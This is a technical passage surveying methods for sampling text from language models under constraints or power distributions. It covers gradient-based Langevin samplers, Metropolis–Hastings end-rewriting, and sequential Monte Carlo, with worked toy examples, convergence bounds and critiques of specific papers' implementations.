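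Sana and colleagues offer a second argument for slow mixing, which they describe as an empirical certificate. They take texts of 100 tokens of which at least 90 are exclamation marks, and ask whether a chain at the edge of this region tends to move inwards. In 200 sampled texts with exactly 90 exclamation marks, the expected number after one step was always higher, by at least 0.024 at τ = 1. They conclude that the time to escape grows exponentially with the length of the text. The sample supports a drift towards more exclamation marks, but it falls well short of a certificate, because there are about 17 trillion ways to place 90 exclamation marks in 100 positions, before counting the choices for the other ten words. They also tested only one count at one length, whereas an exponential escape time would require the drift to hold at every text across a whole range of counts, and to persist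 as texts grow longer.

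## Samplers guided by gradients

A masked model can suggest words that fit the text on both sides of a blank, but a left-to-right model cannot. Most random changes make a likely text very unlikely, so a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that proposes them has an acceptance rate near zero, as Du and colleagues point out. Scoring every possible single-token replacement would find the good ones, but a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million to score.

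A gradient gives a rough estimate of the energy change for all million replacements at once. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything it computes afterwards varies smoothly with those numbers. One forward and one backward pass therefore yield ∇E, the rate at which the energy E changes with each number in each embedding. Lower energy means a better text, and the target is exp(−E)/Z. Replacing a word whose embedding is v with one whose embedding is v′ changes the energy by roughly ∇E · (v′ − v), which is quick to compute for every word at every position.

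Gradients are hard to use here because they describe very small moves, while replacing a word is a jump. The model also assigns energies to the points in between, which don't correspond to any word. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) reports that when the embeddings could move freely, most of the low-energy results were garbled text.

### The Langevin update and the way back to words

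Langevin dynamics is the simplest sampler that uses gradients. If e stands for all the embeddings of a text, one update is

e′ = e − (h/2)∇E(e) + √h · ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term moves the text downhill in energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the bottom.

In a continuous space, the limiting distribution of this chain approaches the target as h shrinks, but it is slightly wrong at any fixed h. For example, if e is a single number and E(e) = e²/2, the target is a normal distribution with variance 1. The update multiplies e by 1 − h/2 and adds noise of variance h, so the chain's limiting variance is 1/(1 − h/4), which is 1.33 when h = 1. Dai and Du give the standard remedy for this discretisation error, which is to treat the update as a proposal and then accept or reject it.

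Text adds a second source of error because the sampler must turn e′ back into words. The obvious rule is to pick the word with the nearest embedding. Suppose that only "warm", "hot" and "boiling" can fill the gap in "The soup is …", and that their embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3. Let E(e) = (e − 1)², which gives the words energies of 1, 0 and 4 and target probabilities of 0.265, 0.721 and 0.013.

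With h = 1, the gradient term moves every word to exactly 1, since e − ½ · 2(e − 1) = 1. The noise has standard deviation 1, and the nearest-word rule maps values below 0.5 to "warm" and values above 2 to "boiling". So each step returns "warm" with probability 0.309, "hot" with 0.533 and "boiling" with 0.159. The total variation distance from the target is 0.19, and "boiling" appears twelve times as often as it should.

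This sampler reaches its limit in one step and its successive words are independent, so comparing runs would not expose the error.

### COLD and MuCoLa

Two methods from 2022 apply Langevin dynamics to language models, and neither has an accept-or-reject step. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives every word in the vocabulary a score at every position and updates the scores instead of the embeddings. The model's input at each position is a weighted average of embeddings. After 2,000 updates, COLD builds the text from left to right. At each position it takes the words that are most likely under the language model and picks the one with the highest score.

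COLD's noise schedule also changes the target. Its updates multiply the gradient by 0.1, which corresponds to h = 0.2, so Langevin dynamics would need noise of variance 0.2 throughout. COLD instead lowers its noise setting in stages from 1 to 0.01. Even if 0.01 is the variance and not the standard deviation, it is a twentieth of the required variance, and updates with so little noise approach exp(−20E) instead of exp(−E). Qin and colleagues accurately describe the schedule as a move from exploration to optimisation. They also select the best of several outputs in their experiments.

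The rounding step introduces a further bias. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with the words "water" and "beer" in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, the conference version of their December 2023 paper. Suppose the two words are equally likely under the target, but "beer" has slang synonyms close by in embedding space. A continuous sampler lands near each word equally often, but many of the points near "beer" round to "hooch" or "booze", so "beer" comes out too rarely.

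MuCoLa, the method of Kumar and colleagues, moves the embeddings and projects each one to the nearest word after every update. Its noise variance falls to a twentieth of the Langevin value over the first 100 of at most 250 updates. Its energy also changes during the run, because the weight on each constraint rises while the text violates it and falls once the text satisfies it. The run stops early if the text stops changing and gradually increasing the step size does not change it. Otherwise, MuCoLa returns the most likely text that occurred at least five times. Kumar and colleagues argue that when the constraints hold, the output is a sample from the language model. The selection rule alone prevents this, because it favours likely texts over the less likely ones that a sampler should also return.

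MuCoLa would have the wrong limiting distribution even with a fixed energy, the right noise and no selection. Du and colleagues observe that its update uses the slope of the energy at each word but not the energy itself. In the soup example, we could redraw the curve so that "boiling" had an energy of 10 while the slopes at all three words stayed the same. This would change the target but not MuCoLa's behaviour, so MuCoLa can be right for at most one of the infinitely many energies that share those slopes.

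An acceptance step would fix this, but no one can currently compute it. It requires the probability of landing on each word, which is the integral of a normal distribution over the region of embedding space closest to that word. In one dimension, this integral can be found from a table of the normal distribution. But GPT-2's embeddings have on the order of 1,000 dimensions, and Du and colleagues found that current algorithms for such integrals barely work in 100.

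### Spreading each word over a region

Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, tried to make the continuous approach exact. The Voronoi cell of a word is the set of points closer to its embedding than to any other, so in the soup example the cell of "hot" runs from 0.5 to 2. They placed a truncated normal density over each cell, scaled so that it integrates to the word's probability. If a sampler draws correctly from this density, rounding each draw to the nearest word gives a correct draw from the target.

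Amini and colleagues sample from the density with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the current point a random momentum, simulates its motion over the energy surface for several steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. Langevin dynamics corresponds to a single step. The density jumps at the border between cells, so the simulated path has to bend or bounce there. They prove that the method satisfies detailed balance.

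The proof assumes the right scaling factors, which are the same intractable integrals over cells. The working code leaves them out, according to Du and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the method. Omitting them multiplies each text's probability by the volumes of its words' cells. If 20 words in a text each have a cell 10 per cent larger than average, the text gets 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times the weight it should have.

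A small test can miss this flaw. Du and colleagues compared samplers on a ring of five tokens, each with two possible values, where they could compute the target distribution exactly. Structured Voronoi Sampling did best because the two values are symmetric, so their cells have equal volume and the missing factors cancel. MuCoLa's limiting distribution was close to the target at some step sizes but never matched it, and the limiting distribution of a COLD-like sampler was far off.

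### Proposals made directly on words

Du and colleagues avoid the integrals by never leaving the set of words. Their Langevin-based sampler proposes a text x′ with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − (1/2h) ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ),

where x and x′ stand for the embeddings of the two texts and ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute differences between them, each raised to the power p. The first term favours texts that the gradient predicts to have lower energy. The second penalises distant texts, for which the prediction is unreliable.

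With p = 2, this is the Langevin update in another form. The Langevin proposal is a normal density with exponent −(1/2h)‖x′ − x + (h/2)∇E‖². Expanding the square gives the two terms above plus one that does not involve x′ and so cancels when the proposal is normalised. With GPT-2, large differences in a few coordinates distorted the squared penalty and led to many rejections, so Du and colleagues used p = 1.

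Both terms are sums over positions, so the sampler can draw a word for every position in parallel, each from its own distribution over the vocabulary. This makes the probabilities of the move and its reverse easy to compute, so the sampler can apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Every text of the chosen length has a positive chance of being proposed, so the corrected chain converges to the target from any start if the energies are finite.

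In the soup example, take p = 1 and h = 1 and start at "warm", where the gradient is −2. The proposal weights are

- "warm": exp(0) = 1
- "hot": exp(1 − 0.5) = 1.65
- "boiling": exp(3 − 1.5) = 4.48

so the sampler proposes "boiling" with probability 0.63 and "hot" with probability 0.23. The energy does fall at first as e increases from 0, and a slope measured at "warm" carries no information about the rise beyond "hot".

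The acceptance step corrects the mistake. At "boiling" the gradient is 4, and the weights for "warm", "hot" and "boiling" are 90.0, 20.1 and 1, so the reverse proposal probability is 90.0/111.1 = 0.81. The target probability of "boiling" is e⁻³ times that of "warm", so the sampler accepts the move to "boiling" with probability e⁻³ × 0.81/0.63, or 0.064. At "hot" the gradient is 0, the weights are 0.61, 1 and 0.37, and the reverse probability is 0.31. The acceptance ratio for the move from "warm" to "hot" is e × 0.31/0.23, about 3.6, so the sampler always accepts that move.

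The second faithful sampler follows Gibbs sampling and changes one position n at a time. It replaces the word v by v′ with probability proportional to

exp(−∇ₙE(x) · (v′ − v) − (1/h) ‖v′ − v‖ₚᵖ),

where ∇ₙE is the part of the gradient that belongs to position n. Without the penalty, this would be the exact conditional distribution with the true energy change replaced by the gradient's estimate. The estimate is so poor for distant words that leaving out the penalty brings the acceptance rate close to zero. The sampler never proposes the current word, which would waste a step, and it applies the same acceptance rule as the first sampler.

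From a random start, the Langevin-based sampler can change several words at once. Near convergence it changes at most one, and about 15 per cent of its proposals change nothing. Du and colleagues therefore also tested a hybrid that begins with the Langevin-based sampler and later switches to the Gibbs-based one.

### What a small step size costs

A sampler can skip the acceptance step and rely on a small h. Du and colleagues prove two results about the uncorrected Langevin-based proposal, both for targets whose energy is a quadratic function of the embeddings. The soup example meets that condition, but a real language model does not.

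They first show that the uncorrected chain's limiting distribution approaches the target as h goes to zero. This depends on the factor ½ in the proposal. Multiplying π(x) by exp(−½(E(x′) − E(x))) gives exp(−½(E(x) + E(x′)))/Z, which is the same for a move and its reverse. For a quadratic energy, the error in the gradient's estimate is also the same in both directions. Detailed balance then fails only because the proposal weights add up to a different total at each text. As h shrinks, the weight for staying put dominates and all the totals approach 1, so the discrepancy vanishes.

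The other result is a lower bound on the mixing time,

(c₁/Z · exp(c₂/2h) − 1) · log(1/2ε),

where c₁, c₂ and Z are positive constants that depend on the target, and c₂ is the smallest distance between two different texts. The bound grows exponentially as h shrinks. An acceptance step does not help, since it can only turn down moves that the proposal makes. The soup example with p = 1 shows both effects.

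| Step size h | Distance from target, uncorrected | Acceptance rate, corrected | Steps that change the word, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 55% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 97% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 99.99% | 1% |

Halving h once more, to 0.05, would cut the number of changes by another factor of about 150.

### Reading acceptance rates and energy traces

In the table, chains with acceptance rates of 55 and 97 per cent move almost the same amount, and the chain with the highest rate hardly moves. A very low rate usually means that the steps are too long for the gradient's estimate to hold. A very high rate can mean good proposals or tiny ones, so it helps to record how often a step changes the text. COLD and MuCoLa keep every update, so their acceptance rates are meaningless.

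An energy trace plots the energy of the current text against the step number. Du and colleagues added a reference line to theirs by sampling 20-token texts from plain GPT-2, which can also generate texts directly. They ran each sampler 100 times from random tokens and compared the average energy with that of 2,000 direct draws. Both faithful samplers reached the reference level within 100 steps. MuCoLa's energy fell, then levelled off before reaching it, and without the reference line that plateau could easily be mistaken for convergence.

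Du and colleagues are wrong to describe the average energy of exact draws as the lowest possible and attained only by the target distribution. A chain that always returned the most likely text would have a lower average. In the soup example, exact draws average 0.32, a chain stuck on "hot" averages 0, and a sampler that returned "warm" 32 per cent of the time and "hot" otherwise would match the exact average without ever producing "boiling". A sampler whose average energy settles at the wrong level has therefore not converged to the target, but settling at the right level is only weak evidence that it has. Tuning an unfaithful sampler to minimise average energy is also risky, because this favours samplers that concentrate too much on likely texts.

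The remaining two experiments measure text quality. One task was to generate text about a given type of food, using a small GPT-2 trained on restaurant reviews. The other was to generate text with a given sentiment, using GPT-2-large. Success is the share of texts that a separate classifier labeled with the target food type or sentiment. Lower perplexity means that the language model assigns higher probability, on average, to each token in the text.

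| Method | Topic: success | Topic: perplexity | Sentiment: success | Sentiment: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 0.12 | 5.1 | 0.55 | 21.3 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.1 | 0.66 | 85.7 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.84 | 32.7 |
| Langevin-based faithful sampler | 0.96 | 6.8 | 0.92 | 39.0 |
| Hybrid faithful sampler | 0.99 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 23.6 |

A third task fixed three words of a sentence in advance. The hybrid's sentences had a perplexity of 55, compared with 77 for Structured Voronoi Sampling, 95 for MuCoLa and 57 for the human sentences that supplied the words.

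These results are good evidence that the hybrid generates text well, but weaker evidence about its convergence. The target in the first two tasks multiplied the classifier's log-probability by 25, so a sampler close to that target should succeed nearly every time, but so would a search for the highest-scoring texts. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate evaluates the text and not the sampler, and they chose the step sizes in these tasks to maximise that rate. Each figure in the table is also based on only 120 or 140 texts of 15 tokens.

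### Work since 2024

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, also apply gradients directly to tokens, but they leave fluency to ordinary left-to-right generation. Their method keeps a guide sequence of tokens alongside the text. A gradient step changes the guide to better satisfy the constraint, and the language model then rewrites the whole text with each word biased towards the guide token at its position. The method saves computation by taking gradients only through the program that scores the constraint. They report better constraint satisfaction than earlier energy-based methods, comparable or better fluency, and decoding twice as fast.

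Pynadath and Zhang present the method as Gibbs sampling from a joint distribution over the text and its guide, but several shortcuts keep it from sampling that distribution. An exact update of the guide would account for how likely the language model is to write the current text under each possible guide. They replace that term with a single gradient step that starts from the text itself. When the model rewrites the text, it takes the highest-scoring word at each position instead of sampling one, and the method returns whichever text best satisfied the constraint. It is better judged as a search method, and we would learn little about its output from a convergence diagnostic.

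*Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling* (Zhou and Tan, 2025) presents a sampler for general discrete distributions. It adds a momentum variable to a gradient-based proposal, which lets the chain keep moving in one direction instead of retracing its steps. The chain satisfies a generalised form of detailed balance, so the target distribution stays stationary. The sampler accepts every proposal when the energy is a linear function of the state, but a language model's energy is far from linear, so guaranteed acceptance does not carry over to text.

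Du and colleagues' samplers keep the length of the text fixed and only replace words in place. The researchers suggest adding insertions, deletions or full rewrites by a prompted language model. Faria and Smith's sampler, which redraws the end of a text, doesn't need gradients.

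## Metropolis–Hastings that rewrites the end of a text

A left-to-right model can write a new ending for any opening, so a sampler can use it to make large changes that still read well. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose a cut, which is a position m in the current text x.
2. Keep the tokens before position m.
3. Have a language model write a new ending, which gives a candidate text y.
4. Accept y, or stay at x.

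A cut near the end changes a few words, and a cut at the first token replaces the whole text. The model that generates the new ending can be the base model, the base model at a lower temperature, or a different model.

### The acceptance probability

Write u for the opening that the step keeps, v for the old ending and v′ for the new one. Let λ(m | x) be the probability of cutting x at position m, and q(v′ | u) the probability that the proposal model writes v′ after u. To undo the step, the sampler would have to cut y at the same position and then write v. Detailed balance therefore requires

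π(x) λ(m | x) q(v′ | u) a(x, y) = π(y) λ(m | y) q(v | u) a(y, x),

and setting the larger acceptance probability to 1, as before, gives

a(x, y) = min(1, [s(y) λ(m | y) q(v | u)] / [s(x) λ(m | x) q(v′ | u)]).

Zhou and colleagues give this formula for the power distribution. Several cuts can lead from x to the same y, because an earlier cut may redraw some of the same tokens. The sampler does not need to sum over these cuts, because if probability flows balance for each cut separately, they also balance in total. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) makes this point for uniform cuts.

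If all texts have the same length and every position is equally likely to be the cut, the two λ terms cancel. For the power distribution the opening cancels too, so the sampler only has to score the two endings. A proposal model that is the base model at temperature 1/α simplifies the formula further. Its probability for an ending is p(v | u)^α divided by C(v), the product of the rescaling constants at the ending's tokens, and therefore

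a(x, y) = min(1, C(v′)/C(v)).

Each rescaling constant is the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. It is close to 1 where the base model puts nearly all the probability on one token and small where it spreads the probability over many. The acceptance step therefore favours endings where, at most positions, the model puts nearly all the probability on one token.

For a long ending, C is a product of hundreds of such constants, so the ratio is often very large or very small. Jiang and colleagues ran a sampler of this kind with the open model Qwen3.5-9B on seven sets of problems. Depending on the set, between 67 and 95 per cent of acceptance probabilities were within 0.01 of 0 or 1. An overall acceptance rate of 50 per cent could thus come from a sampler that accepts nearly every small change near the end and rejects nearly every rewrite from the start. Recording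 the rate separately for early and late cuts is more informative.

### A worst-case bound

In the toy model with α = 2, suppose the sampler always cuts at the first token and proposes at temperature 1/2. It then proposes B's text with probability 0.308 and each of the ten A texts with probability 0.0692. It accepts a move from B to a particular A text with probability 0.1, which is the ratio of the target probabilities, 0.0036/0.16 = 0.0225, times the ratio of the proposal probabilities, 0.308/0.0692 = 4.44. It always accepts the reverse move.

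Since the candidate here does not depend on the current text, we can bound the distance from the target for every possible start. Let w(x) = π(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability of proposing the whole text x, and let M be the largest value of w. The probability of moving from x to a different text y is

q(y) · min(1, w(y)/w(x)) = min(π(y)/w(y), π(y)/w(x)),

which is at least π(y)/M. The probability of staying at x is also at least π(x)/M. So each step behaves as if, with probability 1/M, it replaced the current text with an exact draw from the target. The probability that this has not happened in n steps is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, and the total variation distance after n steps cannot be larger than that. Zhou and colleagues use the same argument in the proof for their own sampler.

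In the toy model, w is 0.816/0.308 = 2.65 for B's text and a tenth of that for each A text. With M = 2.65, the bound is 0.623ⁿ, which is 0.014 after nine steps and 0.009 after ten. This is close to the actual distance from an A text, 0.816 × 0.623ⁿ, which also first falls below 0.01 at the tenth step. Proposals from the unmodified base model needed only seven steps, because that model proposes B with probability 0.4. Lowering the temperature made the proposals worse here, even though the target is itself a sharpened distribution.

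If the sampler cuts at the first token with probability λ, the bound weakens to (1 − λ/M)ⁿ. With uniform cuts in a text of T tokens, λ is 1/T. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of steps needed to converge. Suppose the first token that could have been different is at position b, and the chain starts in a branch with at most half of the target's probability. A uniform cut falls at or before b with probability b/T, so after n steps the chain is still in its first branch with probability at least (1 − b/T)ⁿ. Convergence therefore takes a number of steps at least proportional to T/b. If the choice comes at the tenth of 3,072 tokens, only about one cut in 307 can change it. Their sampler cuts more often where the model becomes uncertain.

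### The staged sampler of Karan and Du

Karan and Du published the best-known sampler of this type in October 2025. It builds a text in blocks of B tokens. At stage k, the target is the power distribution over the first kB tokens, proportional to p(x₁, …, x_kB)^α. The sampler draws the next block from the proposal model, then takes N Metropolis–Hastings steps on the whole text so far, choosing each cut point uniformly at random. The next stage starts from the resulting text.

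The experiments on reasoning problems used α = 4, with the base model at temperature 1/4 as the proposal model. Texts could be up to 3,072 tokens long, divided into 16 blocks of 192 tokens, with N = 10 steps per stage.

They introduced the stages to reduce the risk of exponential mixing times, which they attribute to poor starting texts, poor proposals and length. As evidence of this risk, they cite results for other systems, such as models of magnetism, but they do not calculate a mixing time for a language model. Starting each stage from a sample of the previous stage's target should avoid very bad starting texts. They also expect larger blocks to need more steps, because successive targets then differ more. These are reasons to expect an improvement, but they don't establish how many steps are enough.

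The stages also help because early cuts are more common while the text is short. Over 16 stages of ten steps, an average of about 1.8 cuts fall within the first ten tokens, compared with 0.5 if the sampler took all 160 steps at the full length.

However, most of those early cuts happen in stages with the wrong target, because an early stage ignores how an opening's probability is spread over its completions. In the toy model with one-token blocks, the first stage's target gives B a probability of 0.31, the same as at temperature 1/2. Even if that stage samples perfectly, the last stage must raise B from 0.31 to 0.82. Half of the last stage's cuts fall at the first token, so each step multiplies the remaining gap by 0.81, and after ten steps B has reached only 0.75. In a full-length run, the last stage has about a 3 per cent chance of making any cuts in the first ten tokens, so the early choices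 in the text come almost entirely from the earlier targets.

Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a text of 679 tokens, the average length in their mathematics experiments. Their formula, N·T/(4B), keeps only the leading term of a sum. The stages for such a text end at 192, 384, 576 and 679 tokens, and each step redraws half of the current length on average. The full sum gives about 13.5 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, not counting the first draft of each block.

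The steps are also hard to run in parallel, because each candidate depends on whether the sampler accepted the last one. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing several cuts in advance. If the next cut falls no later than the current one, the text before it is already fixed, so the model can write both endings at once. They report a median speed-up of 1.71 times and prove that the chain's transition probabilities are unchanged, so it still needs just as many steps to converge.

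To choose N, Karan and Du measured accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems. With no steps, the method is low-temperature generation. Two steps per stage raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. Increasing from two to ten steps added at most about the same amount, and accuracy stayed roughly level beyond ten. They also measured the length of the outputs, their likelihood under the base model, the model's confidence when processing them, and the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts. None of these quantities measures the distance from the power distribution. Accuracy would level off if the chain had converged, but also if the only remaining changes required cuts that almost never happen.

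### Sampling under a grammar

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use the same move for texts that must satisfy a grammar. Their proposal model is the base model with masking, so every candidate is valid, and the acceptance step corrects the frequencies. Each chain starts from a masked sample, takes a set number of steps and returns its last text. They compare three ways of choosing the cut:

- Uniform makes every position equally likely.
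- Priority favours positions where the base model's next-token distribution has high perplexity, meaning that the model is unsure how to continue.
- Restart always cuts at the first token and so writes a completely new text.

With Restart, the acceptance probability again simplifies, this time to min(1, R(y)/R(x)), where R(x) is the product, over the tokens of x, of the probability that remained after masking. This follows because masked generation produces x with probability p(x)/R(x). In the earlier constraint example, which allowed B's text and one of the ten A texts, R is 1 for B's text and 0.1 for the A text. The sampler therefore accepts a move from B to A with probability 0.1, which raises B's long-run share from 0.4 under masking to the correct 0.87.

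They prove that the total variation distance from the target never increases from one step to the next and tends to zero, if the sampler can always choose to cut at the first token. They call this property monotone convergence, which makes it sound stronger than it is. No Markov chain can move further from its stationary distribution, and the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so even a chain that changes modes once in a million steps has the property.

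For Restart, the bound from the toy example does give a convergence rate. The ratio w(x) is R(x)/Z and R(x) is at most 1, so M is at most 1/Z and the distance after k steps is at most (1 − Z)ᵏ. This bound is also the probability that k attempts at rejection sampling all fail, since Z is the chance that an unconstrained draw is valid. With Z near 0.004, as in the SQLite task, the bound is 0.96 after ten steps and falls below 0.01 after about 1,150. Restart may converge much faster, particularly if masking removes a lot of probability from every valid text, but confirming this requires measurements.

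Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues made such measurements with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30 program-synthesis problems and 6 sentence-parsing problems. Their baselines were masked generation, which they call grammar-constrained decoding, and ASAp, a 2024 method that records which openings led to invalid texts and lowers their probability in later draws. ASAp converges to the target, but it can take thousands of samples and may get worse along the way. The table gives the factor by which ten steps of each sampler reduced the measured KL divergence, as a geometric mean over problems.

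| Cut | Compared with masked generation | Compared with ASAp |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.11 | 3.99 |
| Priority | 2.42 | 5.08 |
| Restart | 5.07 | 8.70 |

All three curves fell as the number of steps increased, with some random fluctuation. Restart fell fastest, which they found notable because it keeps nothing from the previous text. A likely reason is that masking often distorts the choice of early tokens, and only Restart redraws those tokens at every step. Restart also generates about twice as many tokens per step as Uniform, so comparing them at equal numbers of steps favors Restart.

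These divergences use a reference distribution in place of the true target, whose probabilities nobody can compute. The reference covers only the texts that the samplers produced, weighted by their probability under the base model. If every sampler misses a mode, the reference misses it too. If the collected texts hold a fraction f of the target's probability, renormalising over them adds log f to every divergence, so with f = 0.1 each value is 2.3 too low. This shift preserves the ranking of the methods but changes ratios such as 5.07.

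A second difficulty is that each method contributed only 100 texts. If all 100 are different, as is likely for long texts, the estimated divergence equals a constant minus their average log-probability. A sampler can then score well by returning only very likely texts, as it can with average energy. The samplers improve on masking by this measure, but the curves can't show how far the output still is from the target.

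In the SQLite task, the texts were meant to help a bug-finding program exercise as much of the database engine's code as possible. Scripts from Priority reached 33.7 per cent of the code's branches, and masked scripts reached 28.3 per cent. Among the three samplers, the closer a sampler's measured output was to the target, the less code its scripts reached, although the differences were small.

### Errors that change the target

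A mistake in the acceptance formula rarely makes a sampler crash or produce nonsense. It usually gives fluent text from a slightly different distribution.

A proposal that truncates the next-token distribution cannot produce every text, and many programs truncate by default. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, for example, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least 0.9 and discards the rest. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues list this setting among their decoding parameters, but their convergence proof assumes that the proposal can produce any valid text. If they applied this setting to their proposals, the chain could converge only to the target restricted to texts without a discarded token.

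That restriction can be severe. If truncation removes 2 per cent of the probability at each of 500 tokens, the remaining texts hold 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of the base model's probability. A power distribution loses less because it already gives unlikely tokens little weight. The chain can also get stuck if the starting text contains a token that truncation discards. The proposal can never write that token there, so the reverse probability is zero for every cut at or before it. The correct acceptance rule rejects all those moves, so the token is never replaced.

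The simplest check is to draw a few hundred texts from the untruncated base model and count how many the proposal could generate. The program should also stop with an error whenever a reverse probability is zero.

A related mistake is to truncate the proposals but compute q from the full distribution. This divides each text's stationary probability by the product of the probability masses that truncation kept at its tokens. If truncation removed 5 per cent of the mass at each of 100 tokens, the text would appear about 170 times too often relative to a text for which it removed nothing.

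Temperature can cause the same kind of mismatch. Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from either before or after the temperature adjustment, but the acceptance formula needs both. In the toy model, B's correct share is 0.82. Using the unadjusted values for both p and q gives 0.75, and using the adjusted values for both gives 0.66. You can detect this error by saving some proposals and recomputing both probabilities from the model's full next-token scores.

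For uniform cuts, the cut probabilities λ cancel in the acceptance ratio only when x and y have the same number of positions. If the sampler cuts uniformly within a text's own n tokens, λ is 1/n, and leaving it out multiplies each text's stationary probability by its length. For Priority, λ is the perplexity at the cut divided by the total over all positions. The perplexity at the cut cancels because it depends only on the shared opening, but the totals do not. Leaving them out favours texts with high perplexity at many positions.

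The range of cuts also affects convergence. Zhou and colleagues number the generated tokens from 0 but give a range of cuts that starts at 1. They note in an appendix that their convergence argument also needs a cut at 0. In the toy model, a sampler that never cut at the first token could not switch between A and B.

An exact calculation on a small invented model, with perhaps ten texts of different lengths, catches both mistakes. Running the sampler's own functions on every pair of texts gives the full table of transition probabilities K(x, y), which should satisfy π(x)K(x, y) = π(y)K(y, x) for each pair. Detailed balance still holds if the first cut is missing, so the test should also confirm that every text can reach every other.

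**Inconsistent treatment of length.** At every stage, a text's score must include the probability of the end token if the text has ended, but not if it has only reached the length limit. If the end token had probability 0.01 and the target omits it, then with α = 4 the text gets 100⁴, or 100 million, times its proper weight. It is easy to make a similar mistake from Karan and Du's printed pseudocode, where the target in the acceptance ratio carries the index of the previous stage. Following it literally would omit the newest block from the target but not from the proposal.

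Jiang and colleagues avoid unequal lengths by always generating 1,024 tokens, even after an end token. This is consistent, but the target is now a distribution over strings of 1,024 tokens, including whatever follows the end. Each finished text's weight is therefore multiplied by the sum of the powered probabilities of everything that could come after it. If each further token multiplies this sum by 0.9, ending 100 tokens sooner than another text lowers a text's relative weight by a factor of nearly 38,000. Forcing the end token to repeat with probability 1 removes the problem.

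A sampler's handling of length can be tested with α and the proposal temperature set to 1. The target is then the base model, which can generate exact samples directly. The test starts many chains from such samples, runs each for 50 steps, and compares the lengths with those of fresh samples under the same token limit. The chains start in their stationary distribution, so they need no burn-in and their average length should not drift. If half of the texts had 100 tokens and half had 300, a sampler that cut uniformly within each text and left out λ would drift from an average of 200 towards 250. The test cannot detect a mix-up between adjusted and unadjusted probabilities, which are identical at temperature 1, or the effect of tokens after the end, which disappears when α = 1.

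## Sequential Monte Carlo over partial texts

A Metropolis–Hastings chain repeatedly revises one finished text, and its distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead writes many texts in parallel, from left to right. It assigns weights to the partial texts, called particles, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones, and stops when all of them have ended. SMC has no equilibrium to reach, so burn-in and mixing time do not apply. Its output approaches the target as the number of particles grows, so a diagnostic has to check whether a run had enough of them.

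Researchers applied SMC to word segmentation as early as 2011. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models, partly to escape the dead ends that masking creates. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking, one continuation began "US infl", which did not yet break the rule but had no natural ending that would obey it. In SMC, a particle that reaches a dead end like this loses weight, and copies of better openings replace it.

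### Extend, weight, resample

SMC needs a score s_t for partial texts of every length t, which defines an intermediate target at that length. For finished texts the score must equal s, the score that defines the real target. One cycle has three steps:

1. Extend each particle by a token drawn from a proposal q.
2. Multiply its weight by the incremental weight, w_t = s_t(x₁…x_t) / [s_{t−1}(x₁…x_{t−1}) · q(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1})].
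3. If the weights have become too uneven, resample: draw N particles from the population with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give them all the same weight.

Dividing by s_{t−1} removes the part of the score already included in the weight at earlier steps. Dividing by q avoids double-counting tokens that the proposal favours. A particle whose text has ended stays in the population with its weight unchanged.

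For a hard constraint, the proposal can be the base model with masking, and s_t can be the base model's probability of the partial text. The incremental weight is then the probability that remains after masking. In the toy model, with a constraint that allows B's text and one of the ten A texts, about six of ten particles will begin with A and four with B. Masking removes nothing at the first token, but at the second it removes nine-tenths of the probability after A and none after B, so each A particle has weight 0.1 and each B particle has weight 1. B's share of the total weight is 4/4.6, or 0.87, which is its probability under the target.

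### Estimating Z from the weights

The average weight in this example is 4.6/10 = 0.46, which equals Z. If SMC resamples at every step, it estimates Z by multiplying the average incremental weights from all the steps. If it resamples less often, it multiplies the averages of the weights accumulated between resamplings. The product must include the last step. The pseudocode in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) omits that step, although the paper's derivation includes it. Omitting it in the toy model would give an estimate of 1.

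The estimate Ẑ is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is Z, for any number of particles. The proof uses induction to show a stronger statement: for every partial text x, the product of Ẑ_t (the estimate after t steps) and the population's share of weight on x has expected value s_t(x). Suppose this holds at step t − 1. A particle reaches x by being a copy of x's opening (all but its last token), with probability equal to the opening's share of the weight, and then drawing the last token, with probability q. It contributes w_t, which has q in its denominator, so q cancels and the average contribution is the opening's share times s_t(x)/s_{t−1}(opening). Multiplying by Ẑ_{t−1} and averaging over runs turns the opening's share into s_{t−1}(opening), which also cancels and leaves s_t(x). Summing over all x gives Z.

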